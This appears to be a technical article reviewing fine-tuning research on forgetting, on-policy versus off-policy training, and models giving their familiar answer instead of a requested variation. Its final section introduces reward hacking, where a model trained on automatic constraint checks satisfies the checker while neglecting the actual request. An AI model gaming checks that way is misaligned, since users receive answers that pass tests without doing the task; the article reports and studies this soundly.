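The starting model's correct answers are samples from $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the closest solution in the calculation above, yet training on them lowered scores by up to 34.6 points. The 1B Llama model's divergence from its starting point was 39.3 after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Training on examples close to the starting model evidently doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to it.

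Refreshing the data worked much better. In Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers before each pass, then trains on the correct ones with the usual SFT loss. Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy when the target task was constraint following or MMLU, with mild forgetting or none. Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made little difference except for the Llama models on the constraint task. They conclude that on-policy data protects the model from forgetting, and that refreshing the data once per pass is often sufficient.

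Their measurements fit the KL account only loosely. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Qwen lost 14.0 points on MMLU after Self-SFT at a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost 0.3 after GRPO at 4.1. On SchemaBench, the smaller Llama model lost more MMLU accuracy with reinforcement learning than with SFT, so reinforcement learning doesn't always retain more.

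### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers, and many companies have only examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) to get on-policy training from a fixed set of examples. The same model acts as a student, which receives only the prompt, and as a teacher, which also receives the example answer and a request to answer in its own words.

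For the complaint about a charge after cancellation, the student writes a tag from the ticket alone. Suppose it starts to write "delivery". At that position the teacher, which has the staff's tag in its context, gives most of its probability to "billing", and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The software does this at every token of the student's answer $\hat{y}$:

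$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, d, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $d$ is the example, $\theta$ is the student's weights, and $\bar\theta$ is the teacher's weights, a slowly updated moving average of the student's. The student learned less from a frozen teacher, and training became unstable when the teacher was identical to the current student.

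The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of a set of tool-use tasks without the example and 100% with it. As a teacher, it stayed closer to its usual output than an SFT model did, with a divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. Qwen2.5 3B was too weak a teacher, and SDFT did worse than SFT with that model. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" even though they had been given no text. Training took about four times as long as SFT.

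The IFEval results looked decisive. The starting model scored 74.3%. DFT, a third method, reweights the same examples to imitate on-policy training.

| New task | SFT | DFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 35.3 | 60.4 | 66.8 |
| Tool calls | 49.8 | 60.2 | 71.9 |
| Medical questions | 56.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |

SDFT also scored highest on all three new tasks. But Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new task alone, so the table would leave out an SFT run with slightly lower accuracy even if its IFEval scores were far better.

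### The case for gentler SFT

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) looked for such runs in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They trained the same model for two passes over the same tool-use data, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used to compute it.

| Tool-use training | Tool calls right | Average of six older benchmarks | IFEval |
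|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| SFT, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 |
| SFT, rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batch 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| SDFT, rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batch 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

The gentler SFT run scored 1.0 point lower on tool calls than the harsher one, but its average on the earlier benchmarks was 9.3 points higher. The tool-call test has only 97 examples, so 1.0 point is a single call. IFEval accounts for more than half of the 9.3 points, because a 30-point difference on one of six benchmarks moves the average by 5. Gentle SFT and SDFT scored nearly the same on IFEval.

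Joshi and colleagues then repeated four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell below shows the gain on the target task, followed by the change in the average across five other tasks.

| Model and target | Aggressive SFT | Gentler SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, constraints | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
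| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, constraints | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, gentler SFT learned more than aggressive SFT and forgot nothing, so the 33-point loss from aggressive SFT brought no extra accuracy. In the other rows, GRPO kept some advantage in gain, retention or both, but a much smaller one than it had over the aggressive runs. Changing the settings removed 81% to 100% of the forgetting without changing who wrote the examples. This is strong evidence that off-policy data alone is not enough to cause severe forgetting.

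They left out Countdown because its example answers contain no written reasoning. This lack of reasoning may also explain the most extreme result in *Retaining by Doing*. After SFT on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat answers, fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that answered every prompt with only an equation would get that score. If that is what happened, the drop was due more to the form of the examples than to their source.

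SDFT also outperformed SFT on a harder task, questions from the US bar exam with worked explanations. With settings chosen for both gain and retention, SFT on Qwen2.5 7B gained 23.3 points on the task but lost 9.9 points on average across nine abilities, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When the average could fall by no more than 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates on all three tasks studied, but it could still lose several points of earlier ability for almost no extra accuracy. *iSDFT* (2026) attributes this to the loss being lowest when the student matches its teacher completely, which makes the student move as far as the example has moved the teacher.

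### IFEval within the average

Instruction following makes up only a ninth of the nine-ability average, which also covers code, mathematics, general knowledge, common sense, factual accuracy, refusals and more. The next table shows instruction following separately for the settings that Joshi and colleagues selected. Each cell gives the change in points under SFT, then under SDFT.

| Model and new task | New task | Nine abilities | IFEval |
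|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, chemistry | +34.6 / +37.0 | −1.4 / −3.2 | −9.0 / −15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tool calls | +28.5 / +28.5 | −2.8 / −2.1 | −7.4 / −12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bar exam | +23.3 / +26.7 | −9.9 / −5.4 | −22.9 / −23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chemistry | +26.5 / +29.8 | −1.3 / −3.1 | −4.4 / −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, tool calls | +7.6 / +6.9 | −1.6 / −2.0 | −3.7 / −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, bar exam | +19.9 / +24.6 | −5.3 / −3.0 | −2.2 / −6.7 |

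IFEval scores fell in all twelve runs, usually by much more than the average score. In the first row, SFT lowered the average by only 1.4 points but instruction following by 9, and a gain of nearly 6 points in code offset much of that loss in the average. The paper's subtitle, "SFT forgets far less than you think", is therefore a fair summary of the averages but understates the losses on IFEval.

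On-policy training with SDFT did no better. SDFT never retained noticeably more on IFEval than SFT, and in four of the six rows it lost at least 4 points more. On the bar exam with the 7B model, both methods lost about 23 points, and SDFT's better average there came mostly from mathematics and code. SDFT also learned more in some rows, so the rows don't compare the two methods at equal gain.

The IFEval scores have two further weaknesses. They use instruction-level loose scoring, the most lenient of the usual variants, and Joshi and colleagues ran the test without a chat template. A company's users always reach the model through a template, and the model's losses in instruction following could be larger or smaller with one.

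### Choosing a checkpoint by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing among training runs, based on the gain on the new task ($\Delta_L$) and the change in the average of earlier abilities ($\Delta_R$), which is usually negative. The first rule picks the run with the highest $\Delta_L + \Delta_R$. The second picks the run with the highest $\Delta_L$ among those that lose at most a fixed amount of earlier ability, such as 2 points. With SFT on the chemistry questions, choosing by new-task score alone gained 2.2 more points on the new task than the first rule did, but lost 7.1 more on earlier abilities.

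Neither rule alone protects instruction following. A 9-point fall in the IFEval score lowers an average of nine scores by 1 point, so the first rule would allow it in exchange for a gain of 1.1 points on the new task. A company that needs its ticket tagger to write summaries on request should set separate limits for IFEval and for a set of real summary requests.

Stopping SFT earlier can also preserve instruction following. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on worked reasoning and saved copies during training. The copy with the best average on unrelated benchmarks averaged 59.7% on mathematics and scored 61.4% on IFEval. By the end of SFT, the mathematics average had risen to 62.5%, but IFEval had fallen to 52.1%. A round of reinforcement learning on mathematics then restored most of the average on unrelated benchmarks but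 left IFEval at 52.3%.

Stopping early can't replace a lower learning rate, because Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting starts early in an aggressive run. They also found no warning of it in the training loss or the size of the weight changes, so the developer has to run the older benchmarks to detect it. Their search reduces the number of runs needed. It starts with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, then tries a lower rate if the average has dropped by more than 2 points and a higher one if it hasn't. The search took four runs per task, compared with 21 for the full grid, and found the same best run on two of the three tasks.

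### Thinking Machines' company assistant

In the experiments so far, models learned a task from example answers. Thinking Machines wanted to teach a model facts instead. It trained Qwen3 8B, which had already learned to follow instructions, on internal company documents so that the model could answer staff questions about them.

| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
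| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data was general prompts from *Tulu 3*, answered by Qwen3 8B itself. These answers preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3 32B, which agrees with the InstructReplay finding that a model's own replayed answers protect it best. But no proportion of chat data, even 100%, kept IFEval at 85%. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost instruction following.

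To repair the remaining damage, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation with the untouched Qwen3 8B as the teacher. The trained model answers a general prompt, and the teacher then computes how probable it finds each token $y_t$ of that answer, given everything before it. Each token gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. If the trained model opens with a word to which it gives 0.40 and the teacher 0.05, the advantage is −2.08 and the update makes the word less likely. A word at 0.30 for the model and 0.60 for the teacher gets +0.69. Averaged over the model's own text, the advantage is the negative of the KL divergence from the trained model to the teacher. Researchers call this direction reverse KL, and it is the same quantity as the usual penalty in reinforcement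 learning, except that here it provides the whole training signal.

The step contained no company documents, yet the score on questions about them rose from 36% to 41%. Some of the knowledge was evidently already in the model but didn't show until its answering behaviour improved.

Thinking Machines repaired a model that scored 79%. It reports no attempt to repair the model trained on documents alone, which scored 45%, and later results suggest that deeper damage is harder to undo. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues applied the same repair after SFT, IFEval scores rose from 35.3% to 52.9% in the chemistry model, from 49.8% to 59.1% in the tool-use model and from 56.6% to 67.6% in the medical model. The score before SFT was 74.3%, so the repair recovered between 38% and 62% of the loss.

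Thinking Machines also ran SFT on Qwen3 32B with that model's own answers to general prompts. On average, this training shouldn't change the model, but its IFEval score fell. The proposed explanation is that each small batch differs by chance from the model's true probabilities, so the first update shifts the model slightly. The saved answers then no longer come from the current model, and the errors build up. The company states that any practical learning rate has this effect, but the run it shows used a single rate, carried over from the document training.

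This drift could explain why Self-SFT did so badly in *Retaining by Doing* and why refreshing the answers helped. It would also explain why a low learning rate helps, because the saved answers stay nearly on-policy for longer when the steps are smaller.

### Real conflicts and differences in settings

Differences in learning rate explain much of the dispute. When Joshi and colleagues lowered the rate, the large gap between SFT and SDFT on tool calls shrank to about a point, and most of the gap between SFT and GRPO also disappeared. The rate used in the original runs is uncertain. The appendix of *Retaining by Doing* gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7B and 8B models, but Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the released training script. Their reruns at the higher rate lost 33.0 points on MMLU, close to the original loss of 38.5, so the script probably gives the rate that was used.

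Other differences come from how forgetting is measured. A study can report little forgetting on average even though IFEval scores fall sharply, as in the first row of the nine-ability table. Thinking Machines' result is also compatible with the objection, because raw documents are a different kind of data from example answers, and nobody has published a comparable search over learning rates for raw documents.

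The chemistry results do conflict. *RL's Razor* reports that SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters reached high accuracy on this task only by losing substantial earlier ability. Joshi and colleagues trained the same 7B and 14B models to high accuracy on the same questions, and the models lost 1.4 and 1.3 points. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the difference, since the 7B model lost only 0.8 points on roughly the six abilities that *RL's Razor* used. The learning rates don't explain it either, because their ranges overlapped. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the full extent of the forgetting that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report, even when they chose runs by new-task score alone, and they don't know why.

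Chen and colleagues had tried a low learning rate, which reduced forgetting but never reached the target accuracy, even after ten passes over the data. This contradicts the results of the gentler runs above, but their test used Self-SFT, in which the model can learn only from problems it already solves, and probably much larger batches.

Forgetting may still be linked to how far a model moves from its starting point. Gentle SFT could cause less forgetting because it moves the model less, but Joshi and colleagues didn't measure KL divergence on the new task. Their results do rule out inferring from this link that off-policy examples must move a model far.

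Some examples may still do more harm than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. These tokens are common in outside examples and absent from the model's own samples, and leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training on answers from Qwen3 32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own writing is presumably more like those answers. However, the Gemma model was instruction-tuned and the smaller Qwen3 was a base model, so the Gemma model may have forgotten more because it had more to lose.

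### An experiment that would decide

A fair test would vary only how recently the model generated its training answers. Researchers could train a 7B model on the bar exam and the tool-use task, using answers the model writes with an outside example in its prompt, as in SDFT. One group of runs would generate these answers once and reuse them, a second would regenerate them at each pass through the data, and a third at each step. A fourth group would instead train directly on the outside examples. All four would use the same loss, number of updates, and search over batch sizes and learning rates, with learning rates extending well below 10⁻⁵. The researchers would then compare strict IFEval scores, measured with a chat template, at equal gain on the new task, and record each run's KL divergence.

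If on-policy text matters in itself, the runs with fresher answers should retain more instruction following at every level of gain, even at the best learning rate. If fresher answers only reduce the harm from poorly chosen settings, the groups should differ at high learning rates and perform similarly at low ones. If the only gap is between outside examples and saved answers, that would suggest the content of the examples is responsible.

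*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) comes closest to this design. It compares distillation on text the student generates during training with distillation on fixed text, using the same learning rates and the same direction of KL divergence. Lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting and kept accuracy on the new task comparable. At equal rates, the fixed text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison, the opposite of what the on-policy account predicts. The result may not carry over to a company that trains on staff-written tags, because distillation supplies a teacher's probabilities for every token, while ordinary SFT has only the example's own words.

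## Doing the familiar task instead of the requested one

Suppose the company with the ticket tagger wants to teach new staff to spot mislabelled tickets. A manager pastes in the complaint about a charge after a cancellation and asks the model to tag it with a category that does not fit. The model returns "billing". The tag is valid and would be right for an ordinary request, but the manager wanted any of the other three categories.

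In this kind of failure, the model can do both its usual task and the requested variation on the input, but it gives the usual answer. Unlike format specialization, which affects the form of an answer, this failure leaves the form correct. A tool-calling model fails in a similar way when it keeps using an old tool name after the prompt has defined a new one.

The same output can also come from inability or misreading. To name a wrong category, the model has to work out the right one and then avoid it, and a small model may not manage both. Or the model may miss the word "not" and treat the request as an ordinary one. An evaluator can check for inability by adding a worked example to the request, and for misreading by asking the model which of two tags would satisfy the request. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a mathematical case in which an unusual condition makes a card-guessing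 problem simple, but reasoning models solve a more complicated two-card version instead. The paper classes this as overriding the instruction, not as inability.

### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) measured this failure on three familiar tasks. For each input, they gave a standard instruction and a conflicting one, which asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They used three data sets per task and three wordings of each instruction.

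Let $y$ be the ordinary correct answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the model's answer to the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ its answer to the conflicting one. The instruction-following failure rate is

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y).$$

It counts only items that the model gets right under the standard instruction, which removes those it could not do in the first place. Suppose a model solves eight of ten arithmetic problems when asked normally, and then receives all ten again with a request for twice the answer. (The counts are invented.)

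| Reply to the doubling request | Eight problems solved normally | Two problems not solved normally |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 6 | 1 |
| Twice the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Some other number | 1 | 1 |

The failure rate is 6/8, or 75%. Counting all ten problems would give 7/10, or 70%, but would include problems the model can't reliably solve. The rate doesn't count the reply with some other number as a failure, although the model complied on only one of the eight problems. A low failure rate on arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that the model doubled its answers.

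The models were five sizes of Qwen3.5, all instruction-tuned and run with thinking mode off. The table gives percentages averaged over the three wordings. RACE-Middle tests reading comprehension, Rotten Tomatoes contains snippets of film reviews, and MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems.

| Parameters | RACE-Middle, correct when asked | RACE-Middle, failure rate | Rotten Tomatoes, failure rate | MultiArith, correct when asked | MultiArith, failure rate |
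|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2 | 95.7 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 90.6 | 80.7 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 92.8 | 25.1 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 95.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 97.0 | 17.7 |

When asked for a wrong option on RACE-Middle, the smallest model still picked the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 70% under the standard instruction. The largest model usually complied. The figures in between are harder to interpret because choosing at random would give a failure rate of 25% with four options and 50% with two labels. The 9B model did no better than chance on either RACE-Middle or Rotten Tomatoes.

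Wording also strongly affected the failure rates of the middle-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9B model failed 57% of the time on average, but the spread was so wide that it must have failed less than 7% of the time with one wording and more than 84% with another. A company that tests only one wording could get either result.

The reversal on MultiArith, from 5.2% at 9B to 17.7% at 27B, is less certain than the overall trend. The set has only 180 problems, and the 27B model's rate had a standard deviation of 9 points across wordings. The smallest models' rates on this set mean little because they are based on 16 problems or fewer.

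Farajidizaji and Raina say that their metrics show when a model fails but not why, so some of the small models' failures may be misreadings. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, which makes the extra step harder. The study shows that the failure exists and shrinks with model size in one model family. It doesn't show that fine-tuning causes the failure, because none of these models had been fine-tuned for a narrow task.

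### Larger models and reasoning before the answer

Large models can fail this way too. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) has 1,012 questions in English and Chinese that ask for the opposite of what annotators normally write in training examples, such as code without comments or a deliberately incorrect answer. Judge models score the replies. On the English requests for incorrect answers, o3-mini scored 93.9%, GPT-4.1 scored 30.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The paper attributes the failures to habits from SFT, but it didn't compare any model before and after that training. A model might also decline to give false answers because its developer trained it to be truthful.

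Model versions that reason before answering generally scored higher. The thinking version of Qwen3 235B scored 58.4% on incorrect answers, compared with 21.9% for the non-thinking version. But in the question correction category, the thinking version scored lower, at 5.9% compared with 34.8%. The two versions also differ in their training, so extra reasoning may not be the only cause.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off. Its translation prompts supplied a meaning for a word, and one of the five framings included an instruction to ignore that meaning. Under that framing, GPT-5.5 still used the supplied meaning in 29% of cases without reasoning and in none with reasoning.

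Thinking weakened adherence in two Qwen3 models. With thinking on, the 8B model used the supplied meaning in 98.6% of all trials, up from 56.7% with thinking off. If the five framings had equal numbers of trials, as GPT-5.5's averages imply, the 8B model must have used that meaning at least 93% of the time when told to ignore it. In this test, the prompt leads the model away from the instruction, rather than a trained habit, but the results show that reasoning can improve or weaken adherence depending on the model.

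### MathIF and training for reasoning

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MathIF in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* to test whether models that reason better follow instructions worse. Its 420 prompts combine mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level, with one, two or three constraints that a program can check. The constraints come from a set of 15 that cover length, language and keywords, format, and required openings or endings.

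The main score, hard accuracy, is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint, like IFEval's prompt-level score. It doesn't depend on whether the model solves the problem. A model that solves the problem in its usual style but ignores a ban on commas has done the familiar task, though this is a milder departure than giving the right option when the user asked for a wrong one.

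Qwen3 14B had the highest hard accuracy of the 23 reasoning models, at 50.7%. To test the effect of training, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics. For SFT, they used 18,000 worked solutions by the larger QwQ-32B. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and one variant added a small reward for using the markers that delimit the reasoning. None of the rewards depended on following the constraints. The table shows hard accuracy in per cent.

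| Model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with marker reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Fifteen of the sixteen trained models scored below their starting point, but only Qwen2.5 7B started with a score high enough to fall far. After SFT, the number of prompts on which it met all the constraints fell from 67 to 33, while its average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 23.1%. Most changes in the other three models were ten prompts or fewer, which chance could produce in any single run. The starting models already failed at least 84% of the prompts and seem not to have been instruction-tuned, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the same training would worsen a good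 assistant's instruction following.

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer. They continued RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different caps on response length. Hard accuracy was 17.1% before this training, 19.0% after training with a 1,000-token cap, and 14.3% with an 8,000-token cap. The two caps in between gave almost identical scores, so the trend is weak.

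When the researchers repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3 32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model was evidently able to meet many of the constraints it had ignored.

Later comparisons suggest that the damage depends on how developers train for reasoning. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports instruction-level IFEval scores for many released models. The models DeepSeek made by supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same family and size, by 13.6 points for Llama 8B and 5.0 points for Qwen 32B. But the reasoning models QwQ-32B and Qwen3 32B both scored above 90%, compared with 87.4% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B. These models were released separately,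 so other differences in their training could account for the gaps.

Models find it even harder to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models to reason in a given language, format or length, and every model complied less than 25% of the time. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains models directly to follow such instructions and finds that each alternative method it tested sacrificed either adherence or mathematical skill.

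Qi and colleagues also found that any added instruction can interfere with a task, even an instruction the model would have followed anyway. They took problems a model had solved and added features of its own solution, such as the length or method, as constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved 91.4% of the problems again on average, and Qwen2.5 32B solved 75.0%. Part of the drop comes from asking again, but in mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B solved 86.5% with the constraints and 92.7% with a longer rewording that added no constraints. An evaluator who tests a variation should therefore include a control prompt with an extra instruction that leaves the usual answer correct.

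### Instruction tuning and text the user supplies

A user can also change the task by supplying information. The company might paste into the prompt a new policy that sends all charges after a cancellation to the account team. A model that makes little use of the policy would still write "billing". In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied whether instruction tuning makes models use such text less.

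One study hid a sentence in a long irrelevant passage, asked a question about it, and measured recall as the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the answer. It tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, each before and after its developer's instruction tuning. With the chat template, six of the eight had lower recall after tuning. All eight tuned models did better without the template than with it. In the worst case, recall was 100% before tuning, 84.7% after tuning with the template, and 99.3% after tuning without it. The tuned models had therefore kept the ability to find the sentence but used it less when the template marked the passage as a user's message.

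The proposed cause is that many training instructions ask for things the model already knows, so it can produce the example answer without relying on the user's text. Wang, Bai and colleagues looked for signs of this in the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next one. In every model they tested, the template shifted attention from the user's tokens to the assistant's. Shifting it back by hand raised Llama 2 13B's recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, less than halfway to the 95.8% it reached without the template. The attention shift therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

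Their fix labels the examples that do depend on the user's text:

1. A model that has already had instruction tuning processes each training conversation, and the software measures how much attention its answer tokens pay to the user's tokens.
2. If the average is above 0.6, the software adds a special token to the instruction. This applied to between 10% and 23% of the instructions in three public data sets.
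3. The developer runs ordinary SFT on the labelled data.
4. A user who wants the answer to rely on the supplied text adds the same token to the prompt.

With three base models and three data sets, the token raised scores on SQuAD, a reading test, by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations. The largest gain in the hidden-sentence test was from 33.8% to 70.1%, for Llama 2 7B on one data set. But the same model's rating for general chat fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, and two other combinations also got worse at chat. Wang, Bai and colleagues warn that the token may pick up other features of the labelled examples, such as their style.

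The hidden sentence doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so this test shows that a model can overlook the user's text, but not that it would follow an old rule over a new one in the prompt.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

An experiment on values provides the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can cause the failure. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite attitudes. They trained separate copies of a model towards each attitude in six opposing pairs, then told the models which attitude to follow. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer whichever attitude it was told to follow.

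Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of the held-out questions. SFT on one side reduced this to 27% after 48 updates and 0.9% after three passes through the data. By then the model picked the trained side on almost every question, whatever the instruction. A model trained to prefer detailed plans would choose the fixed itinerary even when instructed to value flexibility. Steerability fell about as much on work and family, two topics that were not in the training data.

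A strong default didn't always require this loss of steerability. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and varied how far the model could drift from its starting point. The trained side became the default at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with the least drift allowed and fell below 25% with the most. A company can apparently make a model prefer one answer and still let users get another by asking.

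Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the trained models could not follow the opposing instruction, or could but did not. They showed a model the same two answers and asked which one expressed a given attitude. Llama answered correctly for both attitudes on 76% of questions before training and 11% after, and it failed this test on most of the questions where it had failed the steering test. They interpret this as mainly an inability to follow the instruction.

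One weakness of that reading is that the recognition test offers the same two answers as the training questions. A model that has learned to pick the trained side would fail the test out of habit, even if it could still tell the attitudes apart. When the researchers removed the options and told Llama to argue for the opposing side, a judge model rated its answers 5.1, down from 6.3 before training, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction. This suggests that Llama could still identify the opposing view, since it could hardly have argued for it otherwise.

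### Quick recovery and what it can prove

To restore steerability, the researchers trained the damaged Llama models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. Recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a few updates and finished at 94% and 95%, respectively. At the end of this training, the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of the questions.

Such a fast recovery suggests that the first round of training suppressed the ability rather than erased it, as with the French that a model recovered in experiments by Luo and colleagues. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because recognition and steering prompts have similar wording and some of the gain may be transfer between closely related tasks, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. The models also ended up more steerable than they started, so the recognition questions must have taught them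 something new. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% after one-sided training, then rose to 66% after training on the recognition questions. Nobody gave those questions to a model that hadn't had the one-sided training to see how quickly it would improve.

The recovered models were also less reliable in practice than the 95% steerability figure suggests. The test compares the probabilities of the two answer letters, and seven of the twelve models assigned those letters less than 20% of their total probability. Steerability still averaged 95% among the five models that assigned them at least half. When the models answered in free text, 13% of the answers were invalid on average, and one model produced valid answers only 21% of the time.

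*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tests more carefully whether a repaired model has relearned a skill or recovered it. The researchers trained 9-billion-parameter models on mathematical reasoning with repeated solutions, then fine-tuned them further on other data. The models then stopped reasoning before they answered. Forcing the reasoning section open did not repair them, but a few updates on correct solutions did. To check whether those updates were teaching mathematics again, the researchers instead used general chat answers that included reasoning but almost no mathematics. These also repaired the models, so the mathematical skill must have survived.

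The company can find out whether its fine-tuning caused the problem by running the reversed request on both the starting model and the tagger. It could choose a few hundred tickets that both models label correctly, ask each model for a category that doesn't fit, and compare the failure rates across several wordings of the request. If the tagger fails much more often, adding some reversed requests to the training data is a reasonable first fix.

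## Rewarding checkable constraints and losing the request

A tagger that returns its usual category overlooks the unusual part of a request. Rewarding a model for passing automatic checks can produce the opposite failure, in which the model meets every condition the user added but neglects the task itself. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score from a checker without doing what the score was meant to measure.

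One constraint in the IFBench benchmark reads "Include exactly {N} numbers in the response." To make a test prompt, a developer fills in N, say with 5, and appends the sentence to an ordinary request. A short program then checks the answer. A simple version in Python could be:

```
import re

def exactly_n_numbers(answer, n):
    return len(re.findall(r"\d+", answer)) == n
```

The function returns true or false, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Like IFEval's checks, it doesn't test whether the answer suits the request. The programmer also has to settle details that the sentence leaves open. This version counts 3.5 as two numbers and misses the word "five".

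### IF-RLVR and unseen constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues call reinforcement learning on such rewards IF-RLVR. They took requests from the *Tulu 3* fine-tuning data and appended up to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new training types. A lookup table of conflicts kept contradictory constraints apart. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The reward for an answer to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

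$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the checker's result for constraint $i$, and the developer sets the multiplier $m_i$ and the weight $w_i$. If these are all 1, an answer that meets three of four constraints earns 3. GRPO then compares 16 answers to the same prompt.

IFBench tests the trained models on 300 prompts. The requests come from real conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The table shows results in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, starting from the version with preference training (DPO) but no reinforcement learning.

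| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

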